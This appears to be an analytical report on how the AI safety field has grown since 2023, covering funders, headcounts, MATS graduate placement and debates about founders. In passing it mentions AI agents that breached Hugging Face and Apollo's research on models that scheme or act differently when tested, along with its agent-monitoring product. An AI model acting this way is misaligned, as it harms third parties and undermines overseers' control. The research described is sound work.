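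The new organizations Coefficient cites are very different from the groups Hobbhahn had in mind. Its largest AI safety grant, $160 million, went to Resolution, a new alignment research organization led by Geoffrey Irving. That would pay for roughly 107 to 320 of Hobbhahn's one-year packages. Twelve days after first talking with the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman, a Fields medallist, Coefficient approved $10 million for him to set up an institute. Hobbhahn wanted the same speed for fairly junior researchers with a reasonable plan. Coefficient also recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood and $68 million over three for Epoch, so a good part of the increase is for expanding existing organizations, as Ben West advised.

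Coefficient Giving's main offer to other founders is Project Tailwind, launched in 2026. Through it, Coefficient invites people to take on critical problems "that no one owns". Coefficient thinks many staff at the leading AI companies could do more good this way. Hobbhahn suggested that a few rejected applicants could spend a year replicating other people's work, but such a group would probably not fit Project Tailwind.

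### Grantmakers as the bottleneck

Coefficient Giving now describes its own staffing as the main limit on its grantmaking. In a May 2026 appeal for applicants, it wrote that dozens of philanthropists hoped to spend tens of billions of dollars on AI safety and governance over several years, but that very few people could find and vet projects for them. It expected each new grantmaker to direct more than $30 million in the first year, and possibly more than $100 million. If it hired one fewer grantmaker, it wrote, that money would usually go unspent for another year.

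Creating organizations makes this shortage worse. Coefficient's staff must find a gap, plan a project, recruit a founder and help set it up, which takes far more work per dollar than judging an application. To make time for this, Coefficient closed one of its calls for proposals. The new policy may therefore help founders whom Coefficient seeks out but make funding harder to get for those who approach it with an idea.

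One commenter asked why Coefficient needed more staff before it could give more money, and named five organizations, including Apollo Research and METR, that could each use another $10 million. The commenter said the Survival and Flourishing Fund hires people from the community for a month or two to move millions of dollars on fairly simple judgments, and argued that Coefficient could do the same if this works and that the fund should stop if it doesn't. Coefficient replied that some good organizations were trying to diversify their funders, others could not use more money well enough to meet its bar, and some were waiting for staff to look at them. It also planned to use much of the new staff's time to create projects, which it said temporary evaluators could not easily do.

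This answers part of the objection, but the last group showed that a lack of staff was holding up some funding. Coefficient also reported that it routinely hires fewer people than planned because it can't find enough strong candidates. The commenter understood that it wanted people with about six years of experience. Coefficient said it had hired several generalists straight from university, and another commenter pointed out that those it named had all gone to Harvard or Oxford. Hobbhahn's complaint that safety employers turned away able people may now apply to funders too.

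Lightcone Commons, a platform from the team that runs LessWrong, is meant to get around the shortage by letting donors rely on outside evaluators and split the cost of a project. It has completed its first round of grants.

Small new groups have also gained a dedicated funder. In 2026 EA Funds closed the Long-Term Future Fund and replaced it with the Transformative AI Fund, which has a full-time head. EA Funds argues that the field lacks organizations because it has many programmes that train people and far fewer that help them start one. The fund is always open to applications, and it expects most of its grants to achieve little or nothing and a few successes to make up for the rest. It takes proposals from anyone because a funder that recruits founders for its own ideas will miss projects it hasn't thought of. The fund is much closer to what Hobbhahn asked for than anything Zhang could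 offer in 2023.

The fund's grants will be small, typically below $150,000. At Hobbhahn's lowest rate, that amount would pay five people for less than four months or two people for nine months. The fund started with about $1 million, enough for six or seven grants of that size. It has promised to report its response times but has not yet committed to a specific one.

### Money from the AI companies

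Alexander Berger, Coefficient's chief executive, projected in September 2026 that AI wealth would add roughly $40 billion a year to American philanthropy. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, describes this as a modelled figure that depended on Anthropic and OpenAI selling shares to the public. Nan Ransohoff's estimate, which EA Funds uses, is $37 billion to $100 billion a year. Both figures cover giving to all causes. If AI safety received 5 percent of $40 billion, it would get $2 billion a year, around twice what Coefficient expects to commit to its technical safety, security and fieldbuilding work in 2026.

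Berger's projection assumes that both Anthropic and OpenAI go public, and Anthropic has since done so. KQED's *Anthropic’s Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall* reports that the company has pledged 5 percent of its shares and that its seven co-founders say they will give away 80 percent of their equity. How much money these pledges yield depends on the share price when the owners sell.

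Stan argues that independent scrutiny of the AI companies is coming to depend on those companies' valuations. Redwood, one of two outside groups that OpenAI brought in after its agents breached Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, runs largely on Coefficient's money. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, asks how likely the leading AI companies are to lose about 80 percent of their value within two years. One commenter on a draft reported an AI model's estimate of 10 percent and would have guessed higher. Chen suspects that the older donors, Jaan Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz, are also heavily exposed to AI, so they might not make up for losses among the new donors. Another commenter thought the lost funding might be acceptable, because safety funding would matter less if AI had stalled.

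The danger to independence is greatest while share prices are high, though a crash would cut budgets. Donors who hold Anthropic shares lose money if a group they fund finds something that damages Anthropic, and the group knows this even if nobody mentions it. An intermediary such as Coefficient puts some distance between donor and group, but it also wants those donors to keep giving. Companies from Seldon's first batch that sell to Anthropic and xAI have even less distance from the AI companies, because a customer can stop buying. Zhang suggested in 2023 that organizations could also seek money from governments and ordinary foundations. Much of that money has no direct tie to AI shares, but the applications are often long, and a three-person team with six months of funding may not have time to write them.

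## Which organizations appeared, and whether they absorbed the talent

Technical AI safety roughly doubled in size between September 2022 and September 2025. McAleese (2025) repeated the earlier count in *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* and found about 600 FTEs in technical work, up from 300, and about 500 in policy, governance and advocacy, up from 100. The tables list 70 technical organizations with 645 FTEs and 45 non-technical ones with 489. After readers pointed out a duplicate and some missing groups, McAleese changed the totals to 629 technical and 500 non-technical FTEs. Three of the technical groups had closed, which left 604 technical FTEs.

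McAleese found organizations with an AI search tool and again estimated headcounts mostly from public information, so the numbers are informed guesses. The fitted curves rise by 24 percent a year for the number of technical organizations and 21 percent for their staff. The staff growth rate is probably too low, because McAleese gave every organization its 2025 headcount in each year since its founding. Google DeepMind therefore appears with 30 safety researchers in 2010, which inflates the early years. With constant headcounts, the staff curve can rise only when new organizations are founded, so it can't show whether existing employers expanded.

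In the two counts, eight existing employers together had 122 technical safety researchers in 2022 and 125 in 2025. Anthropic grew from about 15 to 40, DeepMind from 20 to 30, and the Fund for Alignment Research from 10 to 15. But OpenAI shrank from 20 to 15, the Center for Human-Compatible AI from 25 to 10, the Center for AI Safety from 10 to 5, and Redwood from 12 to 10. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which had 10, ended its technical work. One commenter thought DeepMind's team had more than 40 people, so the true total may be somewhat higher. Still, the comparison supports Hobbhahn's premise that existing employers would not grow fast enough.

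### The new organizations

Thirty entries in McAleese's technical table date from 2023 or later. They account for 243 FTEs, about 40 percent of the active total. Some predate Hobbhahn's post, and not all are the kind of organization he asked for.

| Technical entries dating from 2023 or later | Number | FTEs |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo and Cadenza Labs, which predate the post | 2 | 22 |
| Public bodies: the UK AI Security Institute and ARIA, a British research funder | 2 | 51 |
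| A university group and a team at Meta | 2 | 8 |
| Other groups from 2023, before or after the post | 7 | 64 |
| Other nonprofits and companies from 2024 and 2025 | 17 | 98 |

The last row, the clearest measure of what came after the post, shows that many small groups appeared but employed few people. Goodfire, a company that builds interpretability tools, and Transluce, a nonprofit that studies and tests models, account for 44 of the 98 FTEs. The median organization has three people, and twelve of the 17 have between two and five, the size Hobbhahn recommended for a first attempt.

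Public institutes may have absorbed more of the talent. McAleese gives the UK AI Security Institute 50 technical and 25 non-technical FTEs, but the Cooperative AI Foundation's *CAIF Appoints First CEO* says the institute grew from dozens to hundreds of staff in about two years. Not all of them do safety research, but this one government institute probably created more safety jobs than those 17 organizations combined.

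Nobody seems to have repeated the count for 2026. Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, guessed that the people working on safety might fit on one transatlantic flight, but that estimate is too rough to show a trend. Some of the most prominent new organizations were founded too late for McAleese's table, including Resolution and Jacob Tsimerman's institute, which Coefficient funded.

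Another is the Institute for Responsible Superintelligence, or RESI, a nonprofit in Cambridge, Massachusetts. Its founders are Shafi Goldwasser, a Turing Award winner who co-invented zero-knowledge proofs, the cryptographer Vinod Vaikuntanathan, and Adam Tauman Kalai, who left OpenAI's safety staff to start it. They want to do for AI what modern cryptography did for encryption, by defining safety precisely, proving what is and isn't possible under stated assumptions, and then building mechanisms with known guarantees. RESI may do valuable work and later hire junior researchers, but safety employers had not turned its founders away, so its founding is little evidence that new organizations absorb unused talent.

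### Growth against Hobbhahn's targets

At 21 percent a year, the technical field would take about twelve years to grow tenfold. Hobbhahn wanted tenfold growth every two years and thought that even his slower path required it every five. Growth calculated from the two headcounts is somewhat faster, at 26 to 30 percent a year, but a tenfold increase would still take nine or ten years. The field had about 600 people in September 2025. If it had grown from 300 at Hobbhahn's preferred pace, it would have had about 9,500 by then, and even with tenfold growth every four years it would have had about 1,700.

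Growth looks faster with policy work included, as the combined total rose from 400 to 1,100, or about 40 percent a year. But the non-technical table includes organizations that do much besides reducing severe risks, such as the European AI Office, with 50 FTEs. A researcher at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence thought only about a quarter of its 25 FTEs belonged in the count.

The opposite objection is that McAleese counted only people at AI safety organizations, and many who do such work are elsewhere. A commenter who works on technical safety in academia knew of many researchers there who don't call themselves safety researchers, and McAleese agreed. Another noticed that each new count had raised the figures for past years, because McAleese kept finding groups that had existed for some time. If that pattern holds, the 2025 count might be too low by a factor of 1.5 to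 2, so the true technical figure could be 900 to 1,200, still well short of 1,700. Such an undercount would greatly affect estimates of the field's size but have less effect on estimates of its growth, unless safety work outside the listed organizations grew faster. It may have, since AI safety became much more respectable in universities over these years.

Hobbhahn's targets may have been too high. McAleese thinks a few thousand talented people can make progress on a major technical problem, and gives the example of the Human Genome Project, which had about 3,000 researchers. The technical AI safety field would need five times its 2025 staff to match that, which would take six to eight years at recent growth rates. But one commenter estimated that the number of researchers making AI more capable was growing by 30 to 40 percent a year, so safety researchers may be becoming a smaller share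 of all AI researchers.

### Timaeus, Cadenza and Apollo

Both lines of research that Hobbhahn singled out for funding ended up with an organization. Jesse Hoogland's work applied singular learning theory, a mathematical theory of how models such as neural networks learn, to alignment. It led to Timaeus, which had about eight people in McAleese's count. Kaarel Hänni, who worked on finding out what a language model internally represents as true, led research at Cadenza Labs, which had three people. Cadenza's team had started during SERI MATS, before the post, and commented on *There should be more AI safety orgs* that they broadly agreed and needed funding. Hobbhahn's judgment of promising research therefore holds up fairly well, though the organizations' survival doesn't show that their research succeeded.

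It also doesn't show that the post caused anything. The founders who explained how their organizations began credited MATS. In *MATS Alumni Impact Analysis* (2024), one respondent wrote that Apollo would not exist without the programme, and another thought that Cadenza probably wouldn't exist in any form. The Timaeus respondent found the effect "very hard to say" but guessed that MATS had brought the agenda forward by more than a year. None of them mentioned Hobbhahn's post. The announcement of the London Initiative for Safe AI, a shared office, links to the post, but a link is weak evidence of influence. The clearest case of a direct effect is Nathan Helm-Burger, who found a job through the post.

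Apollo grew from eight people at launch to about 19 in McAleese's count, or a little under 50 percent a year. That is much faster than the field grew, but slower than tenfold every five years. According to Apollo Research's *Apollo Update May 2026* (2026), Apollo had three people in a new San Francisco office, wanted at least ten there by the end of the year, and was about to open an office in Washington.

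In January 2026, Apollo Research (2026) announced that it was leaving its fiscal sponsor, much later than planned, to become a public benefit corporation, a company that can make profits but also has a stated public purpose. Apollo bought the nonprofit's intellectual property at a price set by an outside valuer and raised money from investors led by the venture firm 50Y. It reserved two board seats, existing or future, for mission directors, who are independent of the company and its funders and may put the mission ahead of other interests. The first, AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, holds one of the three current seats, so he can't outvote the other two directors.

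Luthien, which had one person in McAleese's table, is making the same change as Apollo, because its founders found grants too slow and because Seldon Lab accepts only companies.

Apollo now mainly studies whether future models will scheme, meaning secretly pursue aims their developers don't want, and how this changes as models are trained longer and become more aware of being tested. It also sells Watcher, which monitors AI coding agents and can block their actions. Apollo now audits the big companies' models, as it had hoped to do in 2023. The Foresight Institute's profile *Marius Hobbhahn* lists GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 among the models whose system cards, the documents developers publish about a model's behaviour and safety, include Apollo's evaluations.

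Some of Apollo's money has come from the companies it evaluates. The Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* lists Apollo among eleven groups that shared more than $5 million from a fund backed by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and several philanthropists. In September 2026, Apollo argued that outside evaluators need the same access as employees, because tests of a finished model could not have caught problems that arose earlier, such as those behind the Hugging Face breach. That month it also published Hobbhahn's account of testifying in the US Senate on misaligned AI.

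### Whether graduates found jobs

As a rough benchmark for a healthy field, Hobbhahn had proposed that employers should immediately hire at least half of all SERI MATS scholars. The best evidence is in *MATS Spring 2024 Extension Retrospective*, which reports on 36 scholars who had only just finished a longer research period. The field clearly missed the benchmark with this group. Within five months, 61 percent were working full-time on AI safety. But 33 percent were independent researchers and 22 percent were doing PhDs, while only 6 percent, one or two people, worked at technical safety organizations. Another 17 percent had not found employment.

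Earlier graduates did better. In the 2024 alumni analysis, which covers people who finished by summer 2023, 49 percent of respondents were working or interning on alignment or control. But only 46 percent of alumni replied, and if none of the others had such work, the share among all alumni would be about 23 percent. Some respondents had finished two years earlier, so the 49 percent figure doesn't show how many found such work immediately.

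MATS now gives much higher figures. *MATS Autumn 2026 Fellowship* reports that 80 percent of alumni who graduated before 2025 work in AI safety or security, and MATS more recently gave 75 percent for those who graduated before 2026. The lower figure doesn't necessarily mean that graduates' prospects got worse, because recent graduates have had less time to find work. But working in the field is an easier standard to meet than having a job there. The 2024 survey's 78 percent included the 29 percent who did independent research, an arrangement Hobbhahn called a band-aid.

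*Apply to MATS Summer 2026* adds that around 10 percent of alumni have co-founded AI safety startups, including Apollo and Timaeus. At that rate, 446 fellows would include about 45 founders. Some of them started organizations together, so this fits MATS's figure of more than 30 initiatives. If each initiative hired even two or three other people, alumni have created a meaningful number of jobs for people like themselves.

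### More applicants, and a shortage of senior people

Many more people now want to enter the field than in 2023. MATS accepted 33 percent of applicants in summer 2022, about 13 percent in summer 2023 and 4.3 percent in summer 2025. The 2025 figure is about 7 percent if it includes only applicants who completed every stage. In summer 2026 about 2,200 people applied and MATS made about 120 offers. Applications had grown nearly fivefold since 2023, while the number of places had doubled.

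A falling acceptance rate doesn't prove that MATS is rejecting a larger number of able people, since the extra applicants could be weaker. The later rounds are more informative. In 2026, after an AI model had screened out clearly unsuitable applicants and graded the rest, about 600 people reached the final stage, or about five for each offer. That ratio is within Hobbhahn's range of 2 to 20, but it is for training places, and passing those screens doesn't show that someone could do useful research within months.

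Senior people in the field nevertheless complain of too little talent. Before the 2026 Summit on Existential Security, a meeting for leaders in AI safety and related fields, the organizers collected memos from attendees. They reported broad agreement in the memos that the shortage limiting growth was of talent, not funding. This and Hobbhahn's claim can both be true if the people in short supply are founders and supervisors.

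The survey supports this. Only 15 percent of respondents put technical safety research among the sub-fields that most needed significantly more resources, and it ranked tenth of 14. One attendee wanted to recruit experienced people who could start and lead organizations, and thought most fellowships served as internship programmes for the AI companies. But the published answers come from only 59 people who agreed to share them, and the organizers had invited attendees who already worried about these risks. One critic thought that the attendees represented perhaps 30 percent of thinking in the field and that they had read influential memos beforehand. The agreement about talent also came from those memos, so nobody knows how many attendees would have voted for it.

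Experienced people also struggle to enter the field. *New talent is coming to AI safety* reports that thirteen professionals with an average of 15 years' experience called this the most complicated career change they had ever made. Some of the shortage of senior staff may therefore come from how employers recruit. MATS, at least, is creating posts. It aims to double in size by hiring more than 40 people within a year, according to its *Recruiting Lead*, and its autumn 2026 programme added a track for founders.

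### The dispute over founders

Kidd (2025), in *AI safety undervalues founders*, argued that the field gives researchers more status, pay and access to advisers than people who build organizations, so potential founders leave or become researchers. He also blamed funders who had held back young organizations because they feared growth that was too fast. Mentor applications to MATS were rising by 50 percent a year, but the number of working researchers by only 25 percent. Kidd wanted the field to grow 10 to 100 times in eight years. The lower end requires about 33 percent a year, which is far less than Hobbhahn wanted and not much more than the recent rate. Kidd runs MATS and acknowledged the conflict of interest.

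Oliver Habryka, who leads the team behind LessWrong, also wanted more people to found organizations but thought Kidd's reasons were weak. He argued that people who only wanted a bigger field could join Anthropic or DeepMind, which can absorb plenty of people, though he thought the results would often be bad. He worried more about whom growth attracts. Kidd had written that programmes could keep out weak applicants by keeping their standards high. Habryka replied that people who feel entitled to money or a place will learn to game selection, and may organize to weaken the judgment of those who reject them.

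Habryka also doubted that young founders would stay focused on safety. Customers correct a normal startup, but they don't reward a safety organization for reducing extinction risk. Its leaders therefore need their own understanding of the problem, which he thought they should develop and demonstrate by writing in public. He expected leaders without that understanding to build training environments that sound related to safety and sell them to the big AI companies.

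Kidd answered that he knew of only two such firms that had come out of AI safety, Mechanize and Calaveras, compared with about 150 organizations that promoted safety. Habryka replied that this market had only recently become profitable and offered to bet that many more such firms would appear within one or two years, which a count from 2025 can't confirm or rule out.

They disagreed even more sharply about MATS. Kidd said he felt little pressure from rejected applicants and had raised the bar for admission with every programme. Habryka thought the typical participant had become worse, and claimed that half could no longer explain why AI might be an existential risk. Kidd disputed this, citing rising mentor ratings, job placements and coding scores, and thought Habryka was seeing a shift from theory to experiments. Habryka replied that the acceptance rate would also fall if more people were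 gaming selection, and that ratings could rise because newer mentors mainly wanted machine learning skill.

Ratings from the same mentors over several years would help here, but Kidd didn't provide any. His evidence shows that MATS has become better at finding people who can run experiments, but not that those people would choose good problems if they led an organization, which was Habryka's main concern.

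### Hobbhahn's later views

By January 2026 Hobbhahn had moved closer to the market that worried Habryka, arguing in *The case for AGI safety products* that some safety tools could both make money and reduce extreme risks. He defined AGI as AI that could competently run a safety research project that would take a human expert six months or more. He thought monitoring was the most promising product, because many companies will want to watch their AI agents and better methods should carry over to more dangerous systems. He admitted that this was still unproven in practice.

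Nearly all of the argument depends on lessons from today's agents carrying over to future systems. If few do, a product is only a distraction. Hobbhahn also warned that a company might start by selling safety evaluations and then find that customers pay more for capability tests or training environments. He was personally worried about motivated reasoning, since a founder can always argue that more revenue will pay for more safety later. A commenter objected that successful startups usually change direction, so founders should first find something people will buy and turn to safety products once they have money and staff. Hobbhahn's warning applies even more strongly to that plan. He thought most governance work and almost all theory should stay in nonprofits or other settings without profit pressure.

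Hobbhahn still considered talent and ideas a core constraint, but he now gave much more weight to computing power. He expected that a safety organization could usefully spend $10 million to $100 million on compute for automated safety work in 2026 or 2027, with AI systems designing evaluations, attacking models and monitoring agents. At the rates in his 2023 post, $10 million would pay for 33 to 100 people for a year. He thought investors could supply such sums faster than donors, and that compute might become Apollo's largest expense within a few years. He wrote that the AI systems still needed too much human intervention, and that only people already building them would be able to spend so much. If he is right, a new group needs fewer junior researchers than he assumed in 2023, but it needs much more money, as well as people who can break research into tasks that AI can do.

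He also returned to the idea of a trial period for founders. Donors or investors would fund a team for six months while it found out whether its research could become a product. If so, the team would form a company and the money would become an investment. Otherwise, the team would form a nonprofit and keep the money as a donation.
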